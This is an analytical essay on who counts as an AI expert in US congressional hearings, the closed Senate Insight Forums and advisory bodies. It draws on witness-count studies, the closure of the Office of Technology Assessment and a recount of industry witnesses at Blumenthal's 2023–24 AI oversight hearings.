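# Who gets treated as an AI expert in legislative hearings and policy consultations

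## How legislators get advice on AI, and what makes someone an expert

Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rarely know the technology firsthand, so they rely on outsiders to explain it. In choosing those outsiders, they also decide who counts as an expert. On 16 May 2023, for example, a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a series of hearings on rules for AI with three witnesses: Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the field's current methods.

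Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sell AI, and the third had spent his academic career studying the human mind. The senators may have wanted them for what they knew, for the jobs they held, or for what they were willing to say in public.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how Blumenthal presented three witnesses. He told Altman that he wanted him there because Altman had been constructive in pointing out the pitfalls as well as the promise of AI. He introduced Montgomery by her positions, including chair of IBM's AI ethics board. For Marcus, he cited books, companies, a professorship and a record of foreseeing the limits of today's systems. All three appeared as expert witnesses, whom a committee invites to inform it about a subject rather than to answer for their own conduct. The two roles are hard to separate when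 the witness is a chief executive, and Blumenthal did say that he hoped to hold the new technologies accountable.

### Four channels of advice

A public hearing leaves the fullest record. In the US Senate, witnesses can testify only if the committee invites them. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair usually sends the invitation, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff. Afterwards the committee prints the testimony and much other material. The volume for the May 2023 hearing lists the thirteen senators who attended and includes the written questions they sent later. Four senators sent questions to Altman, three to Marcus and two to Montgomery.

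For *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You assembled data on 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 congressional hearings between 1961 and 2018. Most work of this kind sorts witnesses by the organisation under whose name they appear, which is a crude label. The witness list for May 2023, for example, describes Marcus as a professor emeritus and does not mention the companies he had founded. Witness lists also do not show whom the staff interviewed but did not choose, or who declined to come.

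Legislators also take advice in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, reasoning that AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. They held three briefings for senators and then nine "Insight Forums", for which they chose more than 150 guests from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door* quotes Schumer as wanting the best people to talk to one another while senators "just listen". Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that only Schumer and his three co-hosts could ask questions at the first forum. Technology executives dominated that forum's guest list.

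The press and the public could not attend that first meeting. The senators did publish a list of attendees with their prepared texts, as in the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders had to piece together the rest, and Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* was one attempt to do so. A researcher can therefore count names and affiliations and analyse the statements, but cannot tell from them who spoke most or who changed a senator's mind. For a private briefing, outsiders may have even less to study than this, and possibly only a news story. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for one on 16 September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk.

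A written consultation is an open call for comments on a policy question or a draft rule, so the respondents choose themselves. The organisers still frame the questions and decide which answers to act on. American agencies have consulted the public this way since the mid-1940s under "notice and comment" rules, which Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, treats as the minimum of public justification. Where the organisers publish the submissions, a researcher can count who wrote and how much, and compare the comments with the final rule.

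The length of a submission is a poor guide to its influence, however. The back of the May 2023 hearing volume resembles a small consultation, with ten documents that Blumenthal entered from outside groups and individuals. One of them, a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 of the volume's roughly 1,480 pages, but that is little reason to think the Center had most of the senators' attention.

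Finally, governments and international organisations appoint standing or temporary advisory bodies. Montgomery sat on one, the National AI Advisory Committee, which has advised the US President since 2022. A much larger group wrote the International AI Safety Report. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

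An advisory body usually leaves a membership list and a finished text as its record. In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, Hilgartner (2000) examines what such a text can leave out by comparing three reports on diet and health from the US National Academy of Sciences. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. The committees deliberated in confidence and then presented a unified position, so readers could not see where members had disagreed. A researcher can count the members, their employers and the works they cite, but cannot see their disagreements unless someone leaks them, and may miss a cancelled report entirely. Hilgartner doubts that open meetings would solve this, since members may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

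### Expertise as skill and expertise as status

Sociologists of science have long argued about what the people on such panels have that others lack. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans say it is a real skill, which people gain by working in a field. Sociologists had shown that scientists settle their disputes partly by ordinary social means, and some had concluded that experts can be identified only afterwards, once it is clear whose claims won. But politicians have to make decisions before scientists agree, so Collins and Evans look for something that distinguishes experts while the dispute is still going on.

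Collins and Evans base expertise on experience. People with *contributory* expertise know a field well enough to add to it. People with *interactional* expertise cannot do the work themselves but have learned enough to hold a serious conversation with those who can, as a sociologist might after years among physicists. Neither kind requires a certificate. The main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on that land, and government scientists needed this knowledge but were reluctant to take it from them. Collins and Evans call the farmers experts, without the qualifier "lay". By the same reasoning, a qualified scientist speaking outside their speciality has no more technical authority than any other citizen.

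Thomas Gieryn studies how people come to be recognized as experts. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) uses the term *boundary work* for the way scientists publicly describe science to distinguish it from its rivals. One of his cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed for authority with both the Church and practical engineers. Scientists in that position can present their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and Gieryn argues that they choose the description that best justifies their claim to authority or money. He mentions being called to advise in courts and government hearing rooms as one of the rewards. Gieryn's later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* examines such disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming, and finds no stable test that separates science from everything else.

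Sheila Jasanoff applies the point to advisers. She argues that policymakers rarely ask questions a scientist can answer from within one discipline. They want a balanced opinion on matters outside anyone's exact competence, so they are really looking for judgement. In her view, whether the public should trust that judgement depends on three "bodies": the body of knowledge, the expert in person, and the committee or agency that delivers the advice. She thinks American debate focuses on good science and neglects the institution. Hilgartner studies how that institution works, treating advice as a performance in which advisers gain credibility partly by controlling what the audience sees.

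These positions overlap, since Collins and Evans accept that institutions hand out the label of expert. They object that studying the label cannot show a committee whom it ought to hear. The difference affects what can be learned from counting witnesses. A witness list comes close to measuring expertise if expertise is a status, because an invitation from the Senate helps make someone an expert. But if expertise is a skill, the list shows only whom the Senate considered skilled, perhaps wrongly.

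Collins and Evans discuss the managers of large physics projects, who cannot do most of the science they coordinate, and credit them with "referred" expertise if they once did comparable work themselves. By that standard, a chief executive such as Altman is an expert on running an AI company, but whether he or she is an expert on why a model misbehaves depends on what research he or she has done. The executive is also an interested party, and Collins and Evans distinguish an interested party's right to a say from an expert's. Gieryn and Hilgartner would look instead at the executive's office and how the testimony is staged. The executive is invited because of the office, gains standing when a senator thanks him or her, and has a large say in which parts of the company's work the audience sees.

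The gap is wider for a prize-winning scientist. Bengio, who spoke at the eighth Insight Forum, shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. He plainly has contributory expertise in how such systems learn. Collins and Evans would want to know what else he has worked on before treating him as an expert on whether AI will destroy jobs or help somebody make a pathogen. They also warn that scientists one step removed from a dispute tend to be surer of its outcome than those inside it. Audiences do not usually distinguish between the subjects a laureate has worked on and those he has not. A prize is useful as a mark of status because people give it weight across subjects, and a rival who objects that the laureate is speaking outside his field is doing boundary work.

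A person harmed by an AI system, say by a wrongful refusal of welfare benefits, has relevant experience, but Collins and Evans argue that experience is necessary for expertise and not enough on its own. Someone can have vast experience of lying in bed, in their example, without becoming an expert at it. A single bad encounter gives a person a claim to be heard as a stakeholder. A welfare adviser who has worked through hundreds of such refusals has expertise much closer to that of the sheep farmers.

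A committee can give witnesses a standing based on the harm they have suffered, which academic qualifications cannot provide. Ban and colleagues describe a February 2023 hearing on children's online safety at which Senator Dick Durbin presented two witnesses as people personally affected by the issue who spoke for many others. Opponents can easily dispute that standing. Ban and colleagues find that citizens with no organisation behind them offer more anecdote and less analytical information, meaning checkable statements about a policy. Opponents can cite that difference to argue that the committee has heard from a victim and still needs an expert.

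### Why AI makes the question hard

Collins and Evans can explain what makes someone good at astronomy, but they admit they have "almost nothing to say" about why a committee should consult astronomers and not astrologers. They leave that choice to the shared sense of a scientific society. This does little harm in astronomy, but in AI a large part of the dispute over who counts as an expert is about which fields to consult. The Insight Forums discussed jobs, elections, copyright, privacy and national security, and no single discipline covers them all.

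Researchers who study AI's harms form two communities. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could cause severe harm or escape human control, and how to prevent it. AI ethics researchers study the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and traced who had written with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities.

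The divide is real, but those figures probably make it look sharper than it is. Roytburg and Miller's collaboration network used the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them had matched keywords from both sides. But a single stray keyword was enough to put an author in that mixed group, so the percentage does not prove that half the field works on both problems.

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities criticise each other's work. Critics of safety research say it diverts money and attention from harms that marginalised people already suffer to catastrophes that may never come. Critics of ethics research say its calls for justice or inclusion are too general for an engineer to build into a model. A committee chair who invites an expert on AI risk will hear about different dangers depending on which community the witness comes from, though witnesses from both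 may be fully qualified.

Expertise also depends on access to the models. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, largely control who may examine those models and how closely. In his opening statement in 2023, Blumenthal said AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Two years later, Bommasani complained that even basic facts, such as what people use the models for, were still poorly documented, although NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, had received more than 25,000 submissions that year.

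In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were starting to train them to carry out the whole research process. He introduced himself by describing his old job forecasting AI for OpenAI and his reasons for resigning. That was sensible, because a former insider has seen things that a professor has not, although this first-hand knowledge stops at the date of departure. Collins and Evans call the few scientists who work directly on a disputed question the *core-set*. For the newest AI systems, many of these scientists are paid by the companies whose products are in dispute.

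Specialists disagree about how large the danger from AI is and how near. Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. Many ethics researchers think the catastrophes that safety researchers fear are remote. Collins and Evans think that people who cannot judge the science can often still judge the scientists. Such people can ask whether someone has integrity, has been wrong before, or is making a suspiciously self-serving claim. Most importantly, they can notice when mainstream scientists have reached a consensus. An ordinary newspaper reader can therefore be right to reject cold fusion, even when a co-founder of the field, who knows far more about it, defends it.

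Experts on AI often have no settled mainstream view. Bommasani, writing before the UN formed its own scientific panel on AI, knew of no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy, in contrast to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors debate until they agree and use fixed terms of likelihood for whatever remains uncertain. Without a similar process, legislators have to judge witnesses by their character, track record and self-interest. The witnesses who know the newest systems best are often the easiest to doubt on grounds of self-interest.

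## How congressional committees choose their witnesses

Committee staff are the first to judge possible witnesses, because they find candidates and speak with them informally before the chair sends a letter of invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service, staff consider officials, academics, business people, interest groups and private citizens. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only people who share a single view.

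The minority party is the main constraint on the chair's choice of witnesses. In the House, minority members of a committee may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask before it ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) traces this right to a 1970 law and calls it a "backstop", because the majority usually negotiates and invites some of the minority's choices anyway. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee invoked the rule in April 2017 and got a second day. Even when the minority uses this right, the chair sets the time and place and decides whether witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and the committee alone judges which testimony is relevant. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

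Senate witnesses must normally file written testimony at least a day before the hearing, and many committees ask for it two or three days before. Committees seldom limit its length. Witnesses usually give only a short summary at the hearing, and they rarely take an oath at legislative hearings. The committee also decides the order of speakers. It may form a panel of witnesses who disagree, or place a celebrity where the press will notice.

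Members then ask questions in turn, often alternating between the parties by seniority. House members have five minutes each, and several Senate committees set a similar limit, so a witness may have two or three minutes to explain why an AI model misbehaves. Members also spend some of that time sending political messages instead of seeking information. The Congressional Research Service notes that staff may summarise the written testimony beforehand and often draft the questions. The same few aides can therefore find an expert, condense the testimony and decide what a senator asks about it.

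These rules did not cover the closed Insight Forums.

### Who has testified since 1960

These rules leave chairs a good deal of freedom, and witness lists give some idea of how they use it. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You analyse 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, nearly the same data as in their book. They found no affiliation for 23,519 witnesses, which probably explains most of the difference from the book's smaller total.

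Ban and colleagues sorted the rest into 18 types by matching each affiliation against a list of more than a million organisations. They built the list from sources such as lobbying records, the employers of political donors and a directory of federal agencies. Federal officials made up 25 per cent of witnesses, far more than any other type. State and local governments supplied 10.6 per cent, corporations 8.9 per cent, think tanks and universities together 8.5 per cent, and trade associations 6.5 per cent. Only 2.8 per cent were citizens with no affiliation.

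House committees heard almost 30,000 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, and recent two-year totals are roughly a fifth of that. Over the decades, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities has grown, while the share from membership associations and local governments has fallen.

The categories are so broad that a computer scientist who builds neural networks, a law professor and a think-tank analyst funded by industry donations all count as the same type. Ban and colleagues did not try to classify witnesses by ideology, partly because organisations of the same type often disagree. Their data can therefore show when committees call witnesses from universities, but not whether the committees choose the right people there.

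### Counting analytical words

Ban and colleagues also tested whether a witness's affiliation predicts how much analytical information their testimony contains, using vocabulary as a stand-in for that information. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted each witness's use of 134 word stems and symbols, including those for "cost", "data", "evidence" and "compare", and divided the count by the total number of words the witness spoke.

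After adjustment for the subject, the committee and other features of the hearing, officials and researchers had the highest shares of analytical keywords in their testimony, and unaffiliated citizens and religious organisations had the lowest. The gap between officials and unaffiliated citizens was 1.7 keywords per hundred words. Witnesses spoke about 1,923 words each on average, so an official would use roughly 33 more analytical keywords in a hearing than an unaffiliated citizen.

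This measure is crude because it scores a false statistic as highly as a true one. One of the highest-scoring statements in the transcripts was an unfinished question about "higher costs". The measure also misses checkable statements that contain none of the keywords, such as a tenant giving the date a screening program rejected her.

To check the measure, two research assistants compared pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical one in each. Their judgements correlated at 0.6 with the keyword shares, which is good enough for comparing large groups but not for judging one witness. This figure may also overstate the measure's accuracy, because the test used equal numbers of paragraphs from each part of the scale, including the extremes, and that tends to raise a correlation.

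The word list would be especially ill-suited to AI because it includes the stems for "risk" and "technology" but not "model" or "algorithm." A precise account of how an algorithm failed might contain no listed words and so score lower than a vague warning about the risks of technology, which would contain two.

### When committees want researchers

Ban and colleagues then asked what makes a committee invite one type of witness over another, using only the House hearings they classed as legislative, about 31,000. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, for the witness types most relevant here. The estimates are average changes, adjusted for the committee, the subject and other features of the hearing.

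| Type of witness | Average share of a hearing's witnesses | Change when the hearing considers a bill | Change under divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 | no clear change |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 | no clear change |
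| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 | no clear change |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Officials and researchers make up a larger share of witnesses at hearings without a bill. Ban and colleagues think this is because the chair has not yet taken a position and can use the hearing to learn. Once there is a bill, the committee has more reason to find out who will support or oppose it, so it hears from more unions and associations. This explanation is plausible, but corporations also make up a larger share when there is no bill, and they are not neutral sources of information. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, part of the drop in officials' share at hearings on bills may also simply reflect lawmakers coming to speak about legislation. Witnesses from Congress itself account for about half of the gains in share at those hearings.

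The effect on researchers is modest. If each hearing has ten witnesses, 1.9 percentage points amounts to about one extra researcher in every five hearings.

When the president's party does not control the House, committees invite fewer officials and more researchers from think tanks and universities. The researchers' share of witnesses rises by more than a fifth of its usual level. Officials know a great deal about policy, but they work for the president, and a hostile majority has little wish to give them a platform. Ban and colleagues find that the drop in officials occurs mainly on subjects the president stresses in State of the Union speeches and is small on others.

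### What happened when Congress closed its technology office

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own advisers on science, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. The office brought together experts and stakeholders who disagreed, and its reports set out options without recommending one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman says the office took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. In 1977 its founding director resigned amid complaints that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the office. By 1984 it was independent enough to refuse a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

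Only committees could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, and some rarely did. Between 1990 and 1995, the House Small Business Committee asked for one report, while the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space and Technology committees asked for 55. Those two committees had the most to lose when the new Republican majority removed the office's funding in 1995.

Ban and colleagues use this difference to estimate the effect of the closure with a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which measures the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in everyone else over the same period. Comparing the two committees before and after 1995 would not have been enough, because a new party had taken over the House and much else had changed.

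Between 1987–88 and 1995–96, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rose by about 1.05 percentage points at the other committees and fell by about 3.55 points at the two heavy users. The estimated effect is the difference between those changes, 4.6 points. In the next two Congresses it was 1.7 and 3.7 points. Researchers averaged 7.3 per cent of witnesses before the closure, so even the smallest estimate is a fall of about 24 per cent.

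The method assumes that the two groups of committees followed the same trend until 1995. The estimates for the three earlier Congresses are all close to zero, which supports this assumption. But only two committees were affected, and anything else that happened to them in 1995, such as getting a chair with different interests, would look like an effect of losing the office. With so few committees, the usual margins of error are probably also too narrow. The House cut committee staff at the same time, and Ban and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the fall.

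The direction of the result is still interesting, because one might expect a committee that has lost its own scientists to invite more from outside. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees navigate the scientific world, and that nobody was left to do it. Later interviews fit this explanation. According to the American Institute of Physics, a study by the National Academy of Public Administration found a "modest gap" in the help Congress gets with finding experts and witnesses. Interviewees wanted a standing roster to replace individual offices' contact lists.

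### What the findings suggest about AI

The data end in 2018, before Congress took much interest in today's AI systems, so applying them to AI hearings is an inference. Many AI hearings took place before any bill existed. The May 2023 hearing, for instance, was about what the rules should be. Three years later, one broad proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was still a discussion draft.

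If the older pattern holds, early AI hearings should have drawn more officials, academics and companies, and fewer unions and associations, than later hearings on actual bills. Unions would then tend to testify after companies and academics had already told the committee what the problem was. Party control should have mattered too. In 2023 and 2024 a Republican House faced a Democratic president, which should have favoured academics and think tanks over officials. Since January 2025 Republicans have held both the House and the presidency, which should have shifted the advantage back towards officials.

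This pattern may not fully apply to AI hearings. The estimates come from House hearings, and the May 2023 hearing was in the Senate. Its title, "Oversight of A.I.", also contains a word that Ban and colleagues used to separate oversight hearings from legislative ones, so a similar House hearing might not have been in their sample. More importantly, officials have been valuable witnesses because they know how policies work in practice. Developers have much of the comparable knowledge about the newest AI models, so a committee that wants to learn may rely on companies more than committees did in the past.

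### Attempts to rebuild in-house advice

Since the closure, Congress has mostly tried to fill the gap through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes on its behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) dates the GAO's first pilot technology assessments to 2002. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 by 2019, or about one a year. The closed office had issued nearly 750 publications in 23 years, although many of those were background papers and other shorter work. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

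The National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service and adding an office for a congressional science adviser. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Academy did not evaluate bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had already spent years building up the GAO. Two draft bills from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, dated July 2026, propose similar changes. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make the GAO's science office permanent in law, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the adviser's office.

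Other members want to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. House Democrats proposed $6 million for it in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*), and 34 House Democrats backed a request for the same sum in May 2025 (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). In October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Sean Casten, as confident about judging energy technologies but not cybersecurity.

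The proposed office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, fast enough to help staff prepare for many hearings. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that it might employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. Congressional offices already borrow specialists as fellows, some of them paid with outside money. People who came from an AI company would know recent systems well, but they might expect to return there. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it. Similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses.

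Money may not be the only obstacle. Goldman argues that the Office of Technology Assessment closed because too few members used it, and the Small Business Committee made only one request, which fits that view. Ban and colleagues emphasize the Republican leadership's effort to shrink government more. Both explanations can be true, because an office that relies on a few committees for most of its work has few defenders when leaders want to cut it.

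For now the GAO does much of this work. Will (2026) reports in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that the agency plans to speed up hiring of AI specialists after a run of departures from its information technology unit. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *I Want My OTA* (2026) that Congress should not have to rely solely on a salesman to explain a technology. In-house analysts can check a salesman's claims, but they do not always have evidence of their own. The GAO's technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, took its main examples of recent AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting.

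## Who has testified on AI in Congress

The May 2023 hearing with Altman, Montgomery and Marcus was the first of six that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The later hearings covered principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all six and includes a table of each witness's affiliation and category.

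Leach argues in the paper that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking about AI, and writes in the abstract that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Leach says that 21 people testified, but elsewhere counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants" without explaining the sixteen. The table lists 21 names. Three of the hearings had three witnesses and three had four, so no combination of complete hearings adds up to sixteen.

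### Recounting the Senate witnesses

Leach puts some witnesses in one category and others in two, and marks some past ties "formerly". The industry's share depends on which of these labels a reader counts.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses added | Running total | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose only label is technology industry | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | 8 | 38% |
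| Academics who also have that label | Marcus, Bengio | 10 | 48% |
| An AI ethics researcher who also has it | Mitchell | 11 | 52% |
| People labelled as formerly in the industry | Toner, Saunders | 13 | 62% |

The eight people in the first row worked for technology companies when they testified. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Counted this way, industry witnesses are a minority, and they remain one if Marcus and Bengio are added.

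Counting Margaret Mitchell as current company staff would raise the strictest count from eight to nine, a majority. Leach lists her as a former Google researcher and as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but does not make clear whether she still held the second job when she testified.

The last row is the most debatable because it counts William Saunders and Helen Toner as industry witnesses. Saunders had left OpenAI's technical staff and Toner had left its board when the subcommittee called them to its hearing on insiders' perspectives. Counting them as industry gives a fair idea of how much inside knowledge the senators heard, but it may also treat a company's critics as its representatives. David Evan Harris has no industry label in the table, although he testified at the same hearing and was also called as an insider, going by the hearing's title.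 Counting him as industry would bring the total to 14.

The figure of eight or nine is probably the best measure of how far companies could speak for themselves. The paper's own "ten of sixteen" is 62.5 per cent, almost the same share as the widest rule gives, but its count of ten matches the narrower rule that stops at Marcus and Bengio. None of these rules supports the word "overwhelmingly" for the series as a whole.

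The mix of witnesses varied widely between hearings. At the first three, where senators discussed general rules for AI, five of the nine witnesses worked for companies at the time, and seven had some industry label. Three company founders or heads testified at the hearing on deepfakes, along with New Hampshire's secretary of state. No technology company testified at the hearing on journalism, where the witnesses were a journalism professor, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and the heads of two media trade associations.

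Those three media executives also represent an industry. Together with the eight technology company staff, they make up 11 business witnesses, a majority of the 21. But news publishers and AI developers are in dispute over the use of articles to train models, so the combined total is weak evidence of either group's influence.

### The closed forums of 2023

Schumer began the Insight Forums while Blumenthal's series was still under way. According to Tech Policy Press, he said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for a technology that might soon make the world unrecognisable. He wanted the forums to speed up the committees' work and build agreement between the parties.

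In his prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said Congress needed help from the people who build AI systems. He also asked for sceptics from inside the industry and from labour and civil rights groups. He called that morning's guests "a very balanced group".

About 60 per cent of the 22 guests were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, a trade association's page that collects names from news accounts, also lists Bill Gates, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir. The other guests included Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, and Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West. The group included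 sceptics, as Schumer had promised.

Most of the later forums had a more even mix of guests. Of the 108 guests at the first six meetings, Tech Policy Press counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Its civil society group includes unions, civil rights organisations and think tanks as politically far apart as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, so the figure does not show how many guests were critical of the companies.

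Over the first seven forums, 13 of the 127 guests came from labour unions. Five of the 13 attended the forum on the workforce, where they made up a third of the guests. Overall, unions had about a tenth of the places, which is small compared with industry's share but far more than unions usually get. They average 2.2 per cent of witnesses at the House hearings Ban and colleagues studied, and Leach's table lists none.

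Tech Policy Press called the last forum, on national security, perhaps the least balanced of the nine. The 21 guests included people from two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and from one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. Eleven guests came from business. Eight of them worked for companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, and the other three came from an investment firm, a consultancy and the aerospace industry's trade association.

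The union's president, Matthew Biggs, told Tech Policy Press that many technology companies had asked the government to "make big bets on AI", and that he had reminded the other attendees whose money it was. Other guests said they spent little time discussing whether the military should buy more AI at all. If different people had been invited, they might have raised that question.

The published totals for the nine forums add up to 165 places, 15 of which went to union representatives. The number of people is slightly smaller because some came twice. Tech Policy Press counted two such guests, but its lists and the trade association's together show at least four: Karp, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Eric Fanning of the aerospace association and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

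### Who was listening, and who objected

These totals count each forum equally, but senators' attendance varied widely. More than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber, attended the first forum, where company leaders had most of the seats. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended the eighth, on catastrophic risk, and five attended the ninth. Most senators who attended any forum therefore probably saw only the first. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, complained that the first was unbalanced and perhaps also the most visible.

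Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended the first meeting, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why the organisers had shut out the press. Some journalists asked how anyone could hold participants accountable for what they said in private, and others dismissed the event as scripted theatre. Critics also objected that the rules had "muzzled" the senators.

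Some participants saw advantages in the format. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected the first forum to be worthless but said afterwards that she had learned a lot. Guests at later forums could speak more freely than witnesses at a hearing usually can. But the fourth forum had sixteen participants and lasted two hours, which allowed them an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, wanted to return to discrimination in banking but did not get another turn. Several people in the room thought that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, had received a notable amount of time.

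No public transcript exists to test that impression against, and even the official record of who attended can mislead. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer published statements from 15 outside participants at the eighth forum, while Tech Policy Press lists 17 guests. The Senate page omits Ballantyne and Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown University, presumably because they did not submit statements. Anyone relying on that page would conclude that no union attended the discussion of catastrophic risk, at which Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom), their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

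Six of the 21 hearing witnesses in Leach's table also attended a forum: Altman, Bengio, Mitchell, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of the two media trade associations.

### The House, from 2019 to 2026

AI hearings looked rather different before ChatGPT. In June 2019 the House Science Committee held one on the technology's societal and ethical implications. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a report by an association of social science groups, names four witnesses:

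- Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies AI's effects on society
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
- Jack Clark of OpenAI
- Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre

Two of the four witnesses studied or campaigned against harms AI was already causing, and only Clark came from a company. Participants discussed bias, jobs and health care, and several times returned to the need for more social science. By 2023 senators were also hearing from people worried about far more powerful systems. Bengio and Russell, who testified at the second of Blumenthal's hearings, had signed an open letter that year asking laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. Mitchell was the only witness in the series whom Leach labels an AI ethics researcher.

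Congress now holds so many AI hearings that they are difficult to count. *Hearings*, an online tracker of committee meetings, lists about 25 on AI between May 2025 and April 2026, not counting business meetings and entries on unrelated subjects. Six belong to a House series on work and education called "Building an AI-Ready America", and five have titles about China or winning a race. The tracker's coverage is partial by its own description. It omits three House hearings on AI from April, May and June 2025 that are described by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

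One R Street analyst testified at all three hearings, which covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek, American and European regulation, and the federal government's own use of AI. At the first two, the analyst recommended stopping or overriding state AI laws. Committees have an obvious reason to call a witness who has testified recently and can speak about many areas of policy. But this means three entries in a table of think-tank witnesses can be one person making much the same recommendation to different members.

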